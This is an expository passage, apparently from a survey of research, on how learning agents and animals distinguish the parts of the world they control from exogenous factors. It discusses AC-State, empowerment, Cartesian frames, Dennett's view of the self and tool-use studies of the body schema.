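Comparing observations three steps apart does expose it. If the agent chooses its moves at random, there are 27 equally likely sequences of three moves, and 9 of them end at a position with the same remainder as the start:

| Where the agent ends up | Sequences | First move left | First move stay | First move right |
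|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three places to the left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Where it started | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three places to the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three together | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An inverse model that is given only the remainder receives only the information in the bottom row, where each first move has a probability of 1/3, so the remainder gives no information about the first move. The same is true of the other two remainders. An encoder that keeps the true position distinguishes the rows. For example, a shift of three places to the right means the first move must have been to the right. Averaged over all 27 sequences, the uncertainty about the first move is 1.58 bits with the remainder and 1.26 bits with the true position.

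### AC-State

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, built a method called AC-State on this observation. It has two parts:

1. A multi-step inverse model takes the encoded observations at times t and t+k, together with k, and predicts the first action of the sequence. Its training loss is −log P(a(t) | f(x(t)), f(x(t+k)); k), with k chosen at random between 1 and a maximum K.
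2. A bottleneck limits how much the encoder can output. Among the encoders that predict the action equally well, the method looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs.

Without the bottleneck, the encoder could pass on the whole image, including the television, and the predictions would be just as good. The inverse model makes the encoder distinguish between states, and the bottleneck makes it discard any differences the inverse model doesn't use.

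Lamb and colleagues argue for a guarantee in two halves. Under their assumptions, the best possible prediction of the action depends only on the controllable states at the two times, so discarding the exogenous state costs nothing. They then argue that any encoder that merges two different controllable states must do worse at some number of steps, so the smallest encoder with the best predictions recovers the controllable state exactly. This is a claim about unlimited data and perfect training, and it depends on conditions that exclude many real robots:

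| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The controllable state has a finite number of values | Continuous control and, in practice, arms with many joints or several movable objects |
| The agent can get from any controllable state to any other in a limited number of steps | A robot that can break or get stuck for good |
| An action always has the same effect on the controllable state (needed for part of the proof) | A hand that sometimes slips |
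| The agent's behaviour while collecting data covers every state and doesn't depend on the exogenous state | A robot that stops when a person comes near |

They tested AC-State on a real arm that moved between nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with virtual walls between some of them. The arm made about 14,000 random moves over six hours. A camera watched it in front of a television, a colour-changing lamp, flashing lights, four toy drinking birds and people walking past. Afterwards, the researchers tried to read the arm's true position from each method's encoding:

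| Method | Position correct |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder (compresses the image and rebuilds it) | 20.8% |
| Model that predicts the next image | 21.3% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8% |
| AC-State | 99.8% |

Guessing would give 11%. The one-step model ignored the distractions as well as AC-State did, but it merged the three positions in the middle row, the kind of error expected from the argument above. When the researchers trained a separate network to redraw the scene from AC-State's encoding, the arm appeared in the right place and the television was blank.

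### Two gaps in the guarantee

Lamb and colleagues claimed that K needs to be no larger than D, the greatest number of steps needed to get from one controllable state to another. Levine and colleagues found counterexamples. Two states can be distinguished only if the agent could have reached both from the same starting state in the same number of steps, and that number can exceed D. One of their examples has four states and a D of 3, but distinguishing two of the states takes 4 steps. They proved that 2D² + D steps, or 21 when D is 3, are enough whenever any finite number is. Looking that far ahead takes a lot of computation, and the first action usually provides less information about the distant future.

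In periodic environments, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps, no value of K is large enough. Levine and colleagues address this with ACDF, which trains a forward model alongside the multi-step inverse model so that the encoded state and the action must also determine the next encoded state. They prove that any encoder that minimises the combined loss recovers a correct controllable state.

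In periodic environments, the agent's position can also be a poor description of the controllable state. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the flaw in one-step models with a ring of six positions on which the agent must move forwards or backwards at every step. A one-step inverse model can merge opposite positions, leaving three states. But every move takes the agent from an odd position to an even one or the reverse, so whether its position is odd or even alternates whatever the agent does, and is exogenous by the definition. The three merged states therefore correctly describe everything the agent controls, and a multi-step inverse model would do no better by distinguishing all six positions. If the agent could also stay in place, it would control whether its position was odd or even, and all six positions would become part of the controllable state.

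### Leaving out the rewards the agent can't affect

An agent trying to earn a reward may have to separate its own effect on the reward from luck. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a program that manages a mobile phone network and earns a higher reward when fewer customers have a slow connection. The number of customers and their locations strongly affect the reward, but the program controls neither.

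Their split is looser than the one above, because the exogenous state may influence the controllable state, as customer demand influences the network. It only has to evolve independently of the agent. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that depends on the agent, the total expected reward from any state also splits into a sum:

V(c, e) = V_exo(e) + V_end(c, e).

Nothing the agent does changes V_exo, so a policy that is optimal for V_end alone is optimal for the whole problem. Removing the exogenous reward can also make learning much faster. If the exogenous rewards have a variance of 9, the agent's own have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 10. By the bound that Dietterich and colleagues use, estimating the total to a given accuracy then takes ten times as many trials as estimating the agent's own part. Removing the exogenous reward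 doesn't always help, because it can offset the agent's own rewards and make the total vary less than either part.

*Denoised MDPs*, by Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), sorts information by both criteria at once, as *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes. For a robot whose reward depends on how bright a desk is, the sorting might look like this:

| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
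|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The desk lamp | The robot's other arm |
| **Not controllable** | Daylight | A television |

Denoised MDPs counts only the top left cell as useful. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations* objects that the method tends to overlook factors outside the agent's control even when they influence the reward. Whether that matters depends on the reward. If the robot earns more for every extra bit of light, daylight adds the same amount whatever the robot does. But if the robot should keep the desk at a fixed brightness, it has to know how much daylight there is to set the lamp. The sorting also doesn't help much in finding a body, since it keeps the lamp and discards an arm.

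### Acting at random to find out

AC-State needs the agent's actions to be unrelated to the exogenous state. When they are related, things the agent doesn't control can look more controllable than things it does. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a construction in which a hidden cause C drives both the agent's action and a distractor:

a = C + ξ, s = βa + η, d = C + ε.

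Suppose a hidden cause C drives both the robot's action a and a distractor d, while a signal s responds to the action. Let a and d each equal C plus noise, and let s equal a plus noise, with all the noise independent. If C has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a and d has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in s has a standard deviation of 1, the distractor shares about 2.8 bits of mutual information with the action, while the signal the robot controls shares only 0.5. A method that scores points by their mutual information with the commands, as *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control* does, would score the distractor higher. A factory siren that sounds whenever the robot starts its arm is such a distractor if a clock triggers both.

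Liu, Cheng and Bogdan have the agent act at random for a while, which cuts the link between C and the action. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, collects 80 runs of 200 steps with a fixed exploratory movement pattern and 80 with random actions. For each input, it measures the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether that change differs between the two sets of runs. An input that doesn't respond to actions should change by the same amount in both. The method keeps only the inputs whose change differs, and an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on them.

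They tried this on simulated robots with up to 100 distracting inputs, some of which had the same statistics as the robot's real joint signals. These are the average scores with the hardest distractors:

| Task | All inputs | Inputs chosen by mutual information | Inputs chosen by random action | Only the true inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |
| Running | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
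| Walking | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |

In 11 of 12 settings, the method matched an agent that received only the true inputs. The test suits signals that are mostly either controllable or not, such as joint angles, but not a pixel that shows an arm at one moment and a television the next.

Even without a hidden cause, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state can't learn what its actions do. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) analyses this problem in systems where the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, with z the current state and a the action. Suppose the action is always half of z and, apart from noise, the state never changes. The data then fit equally well whether the action has no effect (A = 1, B = 0) or the state would halve at each step without the action to make up the difference (A = 0.5, B = 1). The agent can tell these apart only by sometimes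 acting differently.

Learning which parts of a scene respond to actions is harder from videos that don't record the actions. Methods that learn from such videos infer a "latent action" from the change between frames, and *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows that background changes also affect the inferred action.

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, avoid predicting the world at all and learn only how the results of different actions differ. For each action a, their model learns

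κ(a) = F(a) − average of F over all the actions,

where F(a) summarises what follows if the agent starts with a. Suppose a desk's brightness will be 90 if a robot presses a switch and 50 if it waits. The average is 70, so the effects are +20 and −20. If a cloud lowers both numbers by 30, the effects stay the same. To learn these effects, the researchers copied a simulated state, tried every action from it with identical random events, and compared the results. This removes the cloud exactly, but nobody can rewind a physical robot and its surroundings to try another action. They also describe a version that learns from ordinary recordings, but they haven't tested it.

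### Which one is me?

In a video game with several identical figures, players have to work out which one they control before they can do much else. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues built simple games around this problem and had 124 people play them (*Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023). In their view, a self-representation includes one's body at a particular place and time and the recognition that this body is the agent. The players were nearly optimal at finding their own figure, but learning algorithms that do well at much more complicated games were far from optimal.

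A player can identify the figure they control with a few deliberate moves if the other figures move independently. Suppose there are four figures, and the three the player doesn't control each move in one of four directions at random. After the player presses "right" once, the chance that no other figure also moved right is (3/4)³, or 42%. The chance that no other figure has matched every press rises to 82% after two presses and 95% after three.

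AC-State can also learn which of several agents the actions control, but only if it is always the same one. Lamb and colleagues showed the encoder nine agents at once, each in its own maze, and trained it with the actions of one of them. From 3,000 samples, it learned that agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. The agent was always in the same maze, so the encoder could learn once which part of the image mattered.

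If identical figures swapped roles between rounds, no single image would show which one the agent controlled. An encoder that takes one image at a time would fail however long it trained, so the agent would need to remember its recent actions and what moved after each. This may partly explain why the learning algorithms did badly in De Freitas and colleagues' games, since training rewards an agent for knowing the answer in familiar rounds as well as for knowing how to find it in new ones. People seem to start each new game with a method for finding the figure they control.

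### The lamp, the block and the neck

The colour-changing lamp in Lamb and colleagues' test was exogenous because none of the arm's moves affected it. If one of the moves had also switched the lamp on and off, the lamp would have belonged to the controllable state, which would have grown from 9 values to 18 even though the robot's body hadn't changed. Lamb and colleagues accept this result. Their definition of the controllable state includes objects that the arm can manipulate and even obstacles that block it.

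In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train an encoder together with a one-step inverse model and a forward model. In a test with one dot that the agent moves and another that drifts at random, the encoder kept the first dot's position and ignored the second. The code for a dot's position formed a nearly square grid, although a code that wrapped large distances round a circle could also have satisfied both models. The success therefore seems to come partly from training settling on the simpler code. In another task, where the agent pushes a block around a table, the encoder represented the block's position almost as accurately as the agent's own, because predicting the effect of a push requires knowing where the block is. However, nothing in the code marks which one is the agent and which is the object it pushes.

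The same test leaves out parts of the body that the agent doesn't control. Ivashkov and colleagues used a triangle that could move and turn. When they removed turning from the agent's actions and let the triangle turn at random, the encoder stopped representing its orientation, and a picture reconstructed from the encoder's output showed a blurred blob. When Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State in a simulated house where the camera tilted up and down at random, it learned to discard the tilt, which on a robot would be the angle of its neck.

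| Part of the scene | Part of the body? | Does the controllable state include it? |
|---|---|---|
| An arm the robot moves | Yes | Yes |
| An arm that somebody else moves | Yes | No |
| The arm's fixed base | Yes | No, because it never varies |
| A lamp the robot can switch | No | Yes |
| A block the robot can push | No | Yes |

A robot can't use the controllable state as a list of its body parts, because that state omits an unpowered neck, and the robot needs the neck's position to avoid hitting it on a shelf. In this table, the joint readings can distinguish the arm from the lamp because they match only the arm, but a program with no joints lacks this second signal.

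### A person who reacts

The clean split between controllable and exogenous state also fails when something in the scene responds to the agent but has its own plans. Suppose a person looks up 80% of the time when a robot waves and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The person's gaze depends on the robot's action, so by the strict definition it belongs in the controllable state, along with whatever else affects it, such as how tired or annoyed the person is. The controllable state then no longer has predictable dynamics, and the robot can't always return it to an earlier value, so AC-State's guarantee no longer applies.

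Chen, Wang and Li's approach handles this better because it measures the size of an effect instead of sorting things into two groups. If the robot can only wave or wait, the average chance of a look is 50%, so waving has an effect of +30 percentage points and waiting an effect of −30. If the person's decision to leave for lunch doesn't depend on the robot, neither action has an effect on it. But the approach doesn't set a threshold for how large an effect must be to count. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's test, which gives a yes or no, would include the person's gaze if it had enough data, because it checks whether actions change a signal, not how completely they determine it.

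A person can also affect what the robot does. If a robot stops whenever someone comes within a metre, the action "stop" can be predicted from a nearby person in the image. An inverse model can use that cue, so the encoder learns to represent the person even if the person never notices the robot. Ivashkov and colleagues list this among their method's limits, since a biased policy can make things the agent doesn't control look related to its actions. Random actions would remove the bias, but the robot could not avoid people while taking them.

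## Defining the self by control

AC-State's controllable state left out a robot's unpowered neck and included a lamp. One response is to accept this and say that an agent is whatever it controls. The agent's size then depends on how strictly "control" is defined. The strictest definition comes from the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

### What an agent can change at will

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) places outside the agent anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. The rule comes from the chapter on finite Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions step by step. A robot can choose the voltage for a motor but not the angle the joint then reaches, because the joint may be stiff or something may be in its way. The robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles,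 skeleton and sense organs. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot that collects empty drink cans must decide whether to search, wait or recharge, and its own battery level is part of the situation it faces.

Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, so they count reward as external even when the robot's own computer calculates it. If the agent could set its reward to any number it liked, it would have no task left. The agent's knowledge doesn't affect the boundary, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

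Under this rule, the line between agent and environment can be drawn in more than one place. In a complicated robot, one program may decide where to go and another may turn that decision into joint movements. The first program's decisions are then part of the second one's environment. An exercise in the chapter leaves readers to decide whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

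Taken literally, the rule also excludes parts of the agent itself. A learning agent can't set its own network weights arbitrarily, because the training procedure changes them, so by this rule the weights should be outside the agent. But Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, which presumably includes the weights. The rule works well for separating an action from its results but seems less suited to finding the agent's boundary.

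### Control and care

In *The Origins of Selves* (1989), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines the self much more broadly, with the slogan "You are what you control and care for." The simplest self, for him, is an organisation that distinguishes, controls and preserves some part of the world. A lobster has one, since it doesn't eat itself when hungry. The boundary can move to include a hermit crab's borrowed shell or a beaver's dam.

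A beaver controls its dam only by using its limbs, but Dennett argues that this doesn't put the dam outside the beaver. The beaver also controls its limbs less directly than the nerve signals that drive them, so requiring direct control would put the limbs outside the beaver too, which he thinks is clearly wrong. Sutton and Barto do place an animal's limbs outside the agent. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Sutton and Barto are specifying a learning problem and Dennett is describing a creature that has to keep itself alive.

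People also move the boundary of the self when they talk. A keen driver says "I'm not cornering well" when the tyres are bald, and somebody who regrets a remark says that it wasn't the real them talking. Dennett warns that "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything", and refers readers to his earlier book *Elbow Room* (1984) for the moral side of this. The warning also applies to robots. If a robot's self is only its choice of command, then a collision is attributed to the motor and a dropped glass to the gripper. An engineer investigating the accident needs a definition of the robot that includes those parts.

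Dennett's slogan requires care as well as control, and a robot could have one without the other. It might keep its unpowered arm clear of a shelf, which looks like care without control, or run a machine that it does nothing to protect. Read strictly, the slogan excludes both the arm and the machine from the robot's self. Dennett concedes that every word of the slogan needs refining, and he doesn't provide a test for either control or care.

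### Options set against options

Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, give control an exact meaning. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's, and the dot is a function that maps each pair of options, a from A and e from E, to a world a · e in W.

Suppose a robot can command its arm to rise or to stay down, and a person beside it may or may not hold the arm. The agent's options are the rows, and the environment's are the columns:

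| | Nobody holds the arm | Somebody holds it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Command "rise"** | w₁: told to rise, arm up | w₂: told to rise, arm down |
| **Command "stay"** | w₃: told to stay, arm down | w₄: told to stay, arm down |

A set of worlds S is *ensurable* if the agent has an option a for which a · e is in S for every e. In the table, this means at least one whole row lies inside S. S is *preventable* if at least one whole row lies outside it, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.

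"The arm is down" is true in w₂, w₃ and w₄. The robot can ensure this by choosing "stay", but it can't prevent it, because each row contains a world where the arm is down. So the arm's position is not controllable. "The robot told its arm to rise" is true in w₁ and w₂. The robot can ensure this by choosing the top row and prevent it by choosing the bottom one, so it is controllable. The definition therefore draws the boundary between the command and the arm, as Sutton and Barto's rule does.

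But the answer depends on which columns are included. If nobody will ever hold the arm, the right-hand column disappears and the arm's position becomes controllable. The definition also doesn't depend on how likely each column is, so the arm's position counts as uncontrollable whether a person holds the arm constantly or grabs it once in ten years.

The answer also depends on who counts as the agent. If the robot and the person together are the agent, they have four joint options, one for each world, and the environment has only one. "The arm is up" is now controllable, because the pair can choose w₁ or any of the other worlds, even though the four worlds are the same as before. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a Cartesian frame as a dualistic division of the world in which the agent is still embedded. Someone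 has to choose that division before a frame can be used to work out what follows from it.

### Counting control in bits

Ensuring something is all or nothing, whereas many kinds of control come in degrees. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its later sensations. In *Empowerment* (2013), it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actuators A to its own sensors S′ at a later time:

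𝔈 = max I(A; S′), taken over all probability distributions p(a) of actions.

I is the mutual information defined earlier. Over several steps, A is a sequence of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the original version "open-loop", meaning the agent fixes the sequence in advance instead of adjusting it as it acts.

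For example, a robot on a square grid might be able to move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Its moves never fail, and it can always sense which cell it is in. From the middle of the grid, it can reach five cells with one action, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two actions from the middle of a large grid, it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

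The corner shows why the formula takes a maximum. If the robot chose its five actions equally often there, it would stay put three times out of five, and its actions would carry only 1.37 bits. Choosing so that each of the three reachable cells is equally likely raises this to 1.58 bits. The formula uses this distribution only to score the situation, and the robot isn't expected to follow it, so a cell's empowerment is the same whether the robot stays still or wanders about.

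Unreliable effects contribute less to empowerment. The person who looks up 80% of the time when the robot waves, and 20% of the time when it doesn't, gives the robot 0.28 bits. Effects that the agent can't sense contribute nothing, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. The clock-driven factory siren also contributes nothing, as long as the channel is measured with freely chosen actions.

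Empowerment does not show where the robot's body ends. Suppose the grid robot has a sixth action that switches a lamp. If its sensors register the lamp, its empowerment in the middle of the grid rises from 2.32 bits to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If they don't, switching the lamp looks the same as staying put, and empowerment remains 2.32 bits. Neither value determines whether the lamp is part of the robot, because a researcher has to specify the actions and sensors before calculating empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, and so assumes that this interface exists.

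### The unpowered arm and the stick

A researcher could still try to use the measure to separate body from world by calculating the capacity from the robot's commands to each thing in the scene and setting a threshold. Suppose a robot can send its arm to any of eight positions, and a stick slips out of its grip on one attempt in ten. The table compares three meanings of control. Direct control means that nothing comes between the robot's choice and the thing, complete control means that nothing else can interfere, and partial control means that the choice makes some difference to the thing.

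| | Direct control? | Complete control? | Partial control, in bits per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command itself | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Working arm | No, it goes through the motors | No, somebody may hold it | 3, if nobody does |
| Stick in the gripper | No | No, it may slip | 2.7 |
| Lamp it can switch on or off | No | No, the power may fail | 1 |
| Person who may look up | No | No | 0.28 |
| Unpowered arm | No | No | 0 |

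Requiring direct control excludes everything from the self, including the healthy arm. Requiring complete control does the same unless the researcher ignores interference, and then the self includes the stick and the lamp as well as the arm. If partial control is enough, a threshold of 2.8 bits would separate the arm from the stick, but a firmer grip on the stick would remove the gap. A worn elbow that could reach only two distinct positions would carry at most 1 bit, the same as the lamp. No threshold above zero can include the unpowered arm, over which the robot has less control than it has over a stranger's gaze.

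Measured control also depends on the horizon, the number of commands considered. A robot has zero bits of control over a stick on the table after one joint command, but some after 20, because it could pick the stick up. Similarly, a robot with a second, working arm has partial control of its dead arm because it can lift it, just as it can lift a box.

Counting uncontrolled degrees of freedom explains the difference between a loosely held stick and a tightly held one better than a single number does. Dennett (2019) observes in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that a drone's remote control needs a button, knob or joystick for each degree of freedom the operator is to control, and that any others are out of control. An unpowered arm with seven joints has seven uncontrolled degrees of freedom. A stick that can pivot between the robot's fingers has one, because no motor turns the pivot.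 A firmly gripped stick has none, but that doesn't make it part of the body.

### Who draws the line

Each result so far has depended on something the researcher chose, such as the columns of the table, the sensors or the horizon. Some researchers argue that this is unavoidable.

Nan Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, starts from programs that learn to play video games, which commonly shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or part of the environment, and many learning algorithms behave identically either way. But the choice does change the optimal value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each situation if it plays as well as possible. A situation is the full-size image if the agent does the shrinking, and the shrunken image if the environment does.

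In Jiang's smallest example, two situations are equally likely and only one action is available. The action earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the learner predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that blurs the two situations together is counted as part of the environment, the agent faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, so its prediction is correct. A standard theorem guarantees it an average reward of 0.5. If the blurring is counted as part of the agent, there are two situations, and the prediction is off by 0.5 in each. The mean squared error is 0.25, and the same theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25, or −0.5. This guarantee is useless because the reward is never negative, and the learner still earns 0.5 on average.

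Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from value functions to agency itself. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it senses. They argue that each condition depends on a commitment somebody makes beforehand. For the boundary, they cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of a person depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, they cite causal work by Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that whether their method finds an agent depends on which variables the model includes. The goal also depends on a prior commitment, since a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". They conclude that any measurement of agency is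 relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

The last step seems too strong, because several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues describe their own case as philosophical, with a formal proof still to come. They also mention a way to choose, Dennett's "intentional stance", which is roughly the view that some things are agents because it is useful to treat them as agents. A researcher could turn this into a rule for preferring the frame that predicts or explains the most.

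Suppose two robots each raise both arms or lower both arms at every step, with equal probability and independently of each other. Dividing the scene into one robot and the other gives two parts that share no information, while dividing it into the two left arms and the two right arms gives parts that share 2 bits at every step. An observer can choose the second division, but it gives a worse description, because the observer cannot predict either side well without watching the other.

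Jiang also shows that some results don't depend on the frame. A fixed policy earns the same average reward wherever the boundary is drawn, and Jiang proves performance guarantees that don't change with the boundary either. Once a frame is chosen, the remaining questions have factual answers, as questions about speed do in physics. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. Cartesian frames come closer, since mappings called morphisms allow a kind of translation between frames.

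Better prediction still doesn't settle whether the stick is part of the robot's body, because the answer depends on what is being predicted. During a single reach, treating hand and stick as one rigid piece gives the right answer with the fewest variables. Over a day in which the robot picks up and puts down 50 tools, a model of the body predicts more if it leaves the stick out and treats it as something the robot may or may not be holding. Sutton and Barto similarly allow different boundaries for different purposes. The robot's own task can set the purpose, so the choice need not be an observer's. A robot that has to get through a doorway must count the stick it is carrying, and its unpowered arm too, even though it can't control the arm.

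## How the boundary moves when an agent gains tools, parts or power

A robot carrying a stick through a doorway has to count the stick as part of its width for a few seconds and then stop. A monkey's brain may make a similar temporary adjustment when the monkey uses a rake.

### The felt length of an arm

The recordings of macaques with rakes mentioned earlier come from *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura, 1996). The researchers recorded from a part of the brain where some neurons respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. Maravita and Iriki (2004) describe the procedure in *Tools for the body (schema)*. The monkeys spent two weeks learning to pull in food with the rake. The researchers then mapped the zone in which a moving object made each neuron fire, before and after five minutes of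 raking.

As with the hand neurons, the zone of neurons that responded to touch on the shoulder or neck grew with rake use, from the space the arm could reach to the space the rake could reach. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the expansion faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that this shows a rake becoming part of the body. The study used two monkeys and did not measure precisely how far the zones had grown. The moving objects were pieces of food, and the responses vanished when the researchers used inedible bait, so the neurons may have been responding to the prospect of food. Changes in attention or arousal could also explain the result. They add that brain scans of expert tool users suggest the opposite. When London litter pickers watched video clips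 of hands and of the litter-picking gripper handling objects, their brain responses to the two differed more than novices' did. They grant that the scans measured only responses to seeing hands and tools, and that the brain may handle them differently during movement.

The human evidence for a changed body schema is better. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009), 14 people grasped a block 35 cm away with the bare hand, practised with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then used the bare hand again. After the practice, the arm reached a lower top speed and took longer to arrive, while the fingers closed on the block as before. Pointing slowed in the same way, although nobody had pointed with the grabber. A second group of 18 showed nearly the same pattern. A third group of 17 practised with a 300 g weight on the wrist, as heavy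 as the grabber, and showed no change, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. *Tool-use*, a later review by the same group, reports that people with naturally long arms also reach this way.

People could still reach more slowly because handling an awkward tool made them cautious, which a wrist weight wouldn't do. Caution is a less likely explanation for the result of a fourth experiment, in which 12 blindfolded people pointed with the left hand to spots that an experimenter touched on the right arm. After using the grabber, they placed the elbow and the middle fingertip farther apart than before (p = 0.03, corrected for several comparisons). With 12 people this isn't strong evidence, but the experiment tested felt arm length rather than speed.

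The people's reaches stayed accurate throughout, which is odd if the brain uses arm length the way a robot's controller does. If a controller is set for a 27 cm forearm but the real one is 25 cm, the hand will stop 2 cm short when the forearm points straight at the target. Either people used sight to correct the end of their reaches, or the length that had changed isn't the one that steers the hand. *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema* reports that people who only imagined using a tool also reached with lower peak speeds afterwards. Imagined use provides no new match between sight and touch, so the slower reaches might reflect a revised body model or just a lingering way of planning movements.

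The rival explanation is that attention moves to wherever the tool does its work. Saneyoshi, Takayama and Michimata (2023), in *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*, compared the two with a simple task. They asked 26 students to respond when an asterisk appeared on a table, near the hand, near the far end of a hockey-like stick, or beyond both. People usually notice things slightly faster near their hands. These are the average reaction times in milliseconds:

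| | Near the hand | Near the stick's tip | Beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stick (a small board lay where the tip would be) | 315 | 321 | 324 |
| Holding the stick, before practice | 322 | 319 | 323 |
| Holding the stick, after three minutes of play | 304 | 297 | 306 |

The advantage moved to the tip of the stick, but the area near the hand should have kept it if the body had stretched to include the stick. The differences are under 10 milliseconds, and other experiments found that the favoured zone did stretch along the tool. Saneyoshi and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the training, because raking an object in makes people attend to the whole tool, whereas tapping a puck makes them attend to its end. If so, the effect is a poor guide to where a person's body ends. Cardinali and colleagues' blindfolded pointing doesn't have this problem, since it tested the arm with no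 tool in the hand.

### Controlled things that stay foreign

A tool in the hand is a special case because the hand feels it. Liesner and Kunde (2021) ask in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* whether control is enough to make something feel like part of the body when what people feel doesn't match what they see. In one experiment they describe, people moved a cursor with a hidden hand. The cursor moved in the same direction as the hand for some people and the same distance in the opposite direction for others. Both groups could predict the cursor perfectly, so they had equal control over it, but only the group whose cursor moved with the hand showed signs of ownership. Similarly, people who move a rubber hand by moving their own don't feel that it is theirs if it lies in an anatomically impossible position.

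Liesner and Kunde conclude that control can produce a sense of agency over almost anything, but that ownership also requires "private" signals, which only the agent's own body can generate. For people, these are touch and proprioception. Liesner and Kunde suggest that joint readings or artificial skin might serve the same purpose for a robot.

They also argue from eye movements. Looking to the left shifts everything in view, so if control were enough to make something part of the self, everything visible would be part of it. This argument is weaker than the cursor experiment, because an eye movement changes a person's view of a tree but not the tree. It does count against systems that treat the camera image as the thing to be controlled, and Nico's designers had to deal with that problem when the robot turned its head.

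The monkeys with rakes fit this account. In a version of the experiment that Maravita and Iriki describe, the animals could see their hands only on a video monitor. The neurons' visual zones formed around the hand's image on the screen and extended along the image of the rake. When the researchers removed everything from the picture except a spot at the rake's tip, the zones formed around the spot. The image was far from the body, but it moved as the monkey felt its hand move.

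### Machines that absorb parts

A robot can extend its model to a tool by retraining, as the arm with the plastic stick did. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) changed the body itself, using robots built from identical bars that grow from 28 to 43 cm and shrink again. Magnets at both ends of each bar let it attach to others at almost any angle.

Six loose bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which let it move 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. Each step with the stick covered less ground (0.20 body lengths instead of 0.27) but took 16 seconds instead of 36. The tetrahedron also became less steady and tended to turn off course.

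The robot could lose parts too. Each bar is programmed to contract and let go when its battery is nearly flat. In one test, an operator triggered this in the walking stick after the tetrahedron had latched onto a replacement. The old bar rolled away down the slope, and the robot picked up the new one.

A person controlled every physical experiment by keyboard, and Wyder and colleagues leave sensors and autonomous control to future work, so the robot had no learned model of the body it was assembling. They also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each with random commands. The flat shape appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, and that the bars could therefore "grow" by acting at random. Given these results, the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%, and it could be far lower.

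The experiment separates control from attachment. The operator's interface can send commands to any selected bar, presumably including the seventh one before the tetrahedron reached it. If a program in the operator's place had defined its body as whatever obeyed its commands, it would have counted the loose bar as part of its body from the start. It would also have stopped counting a dead bar that was still attached to the frame.

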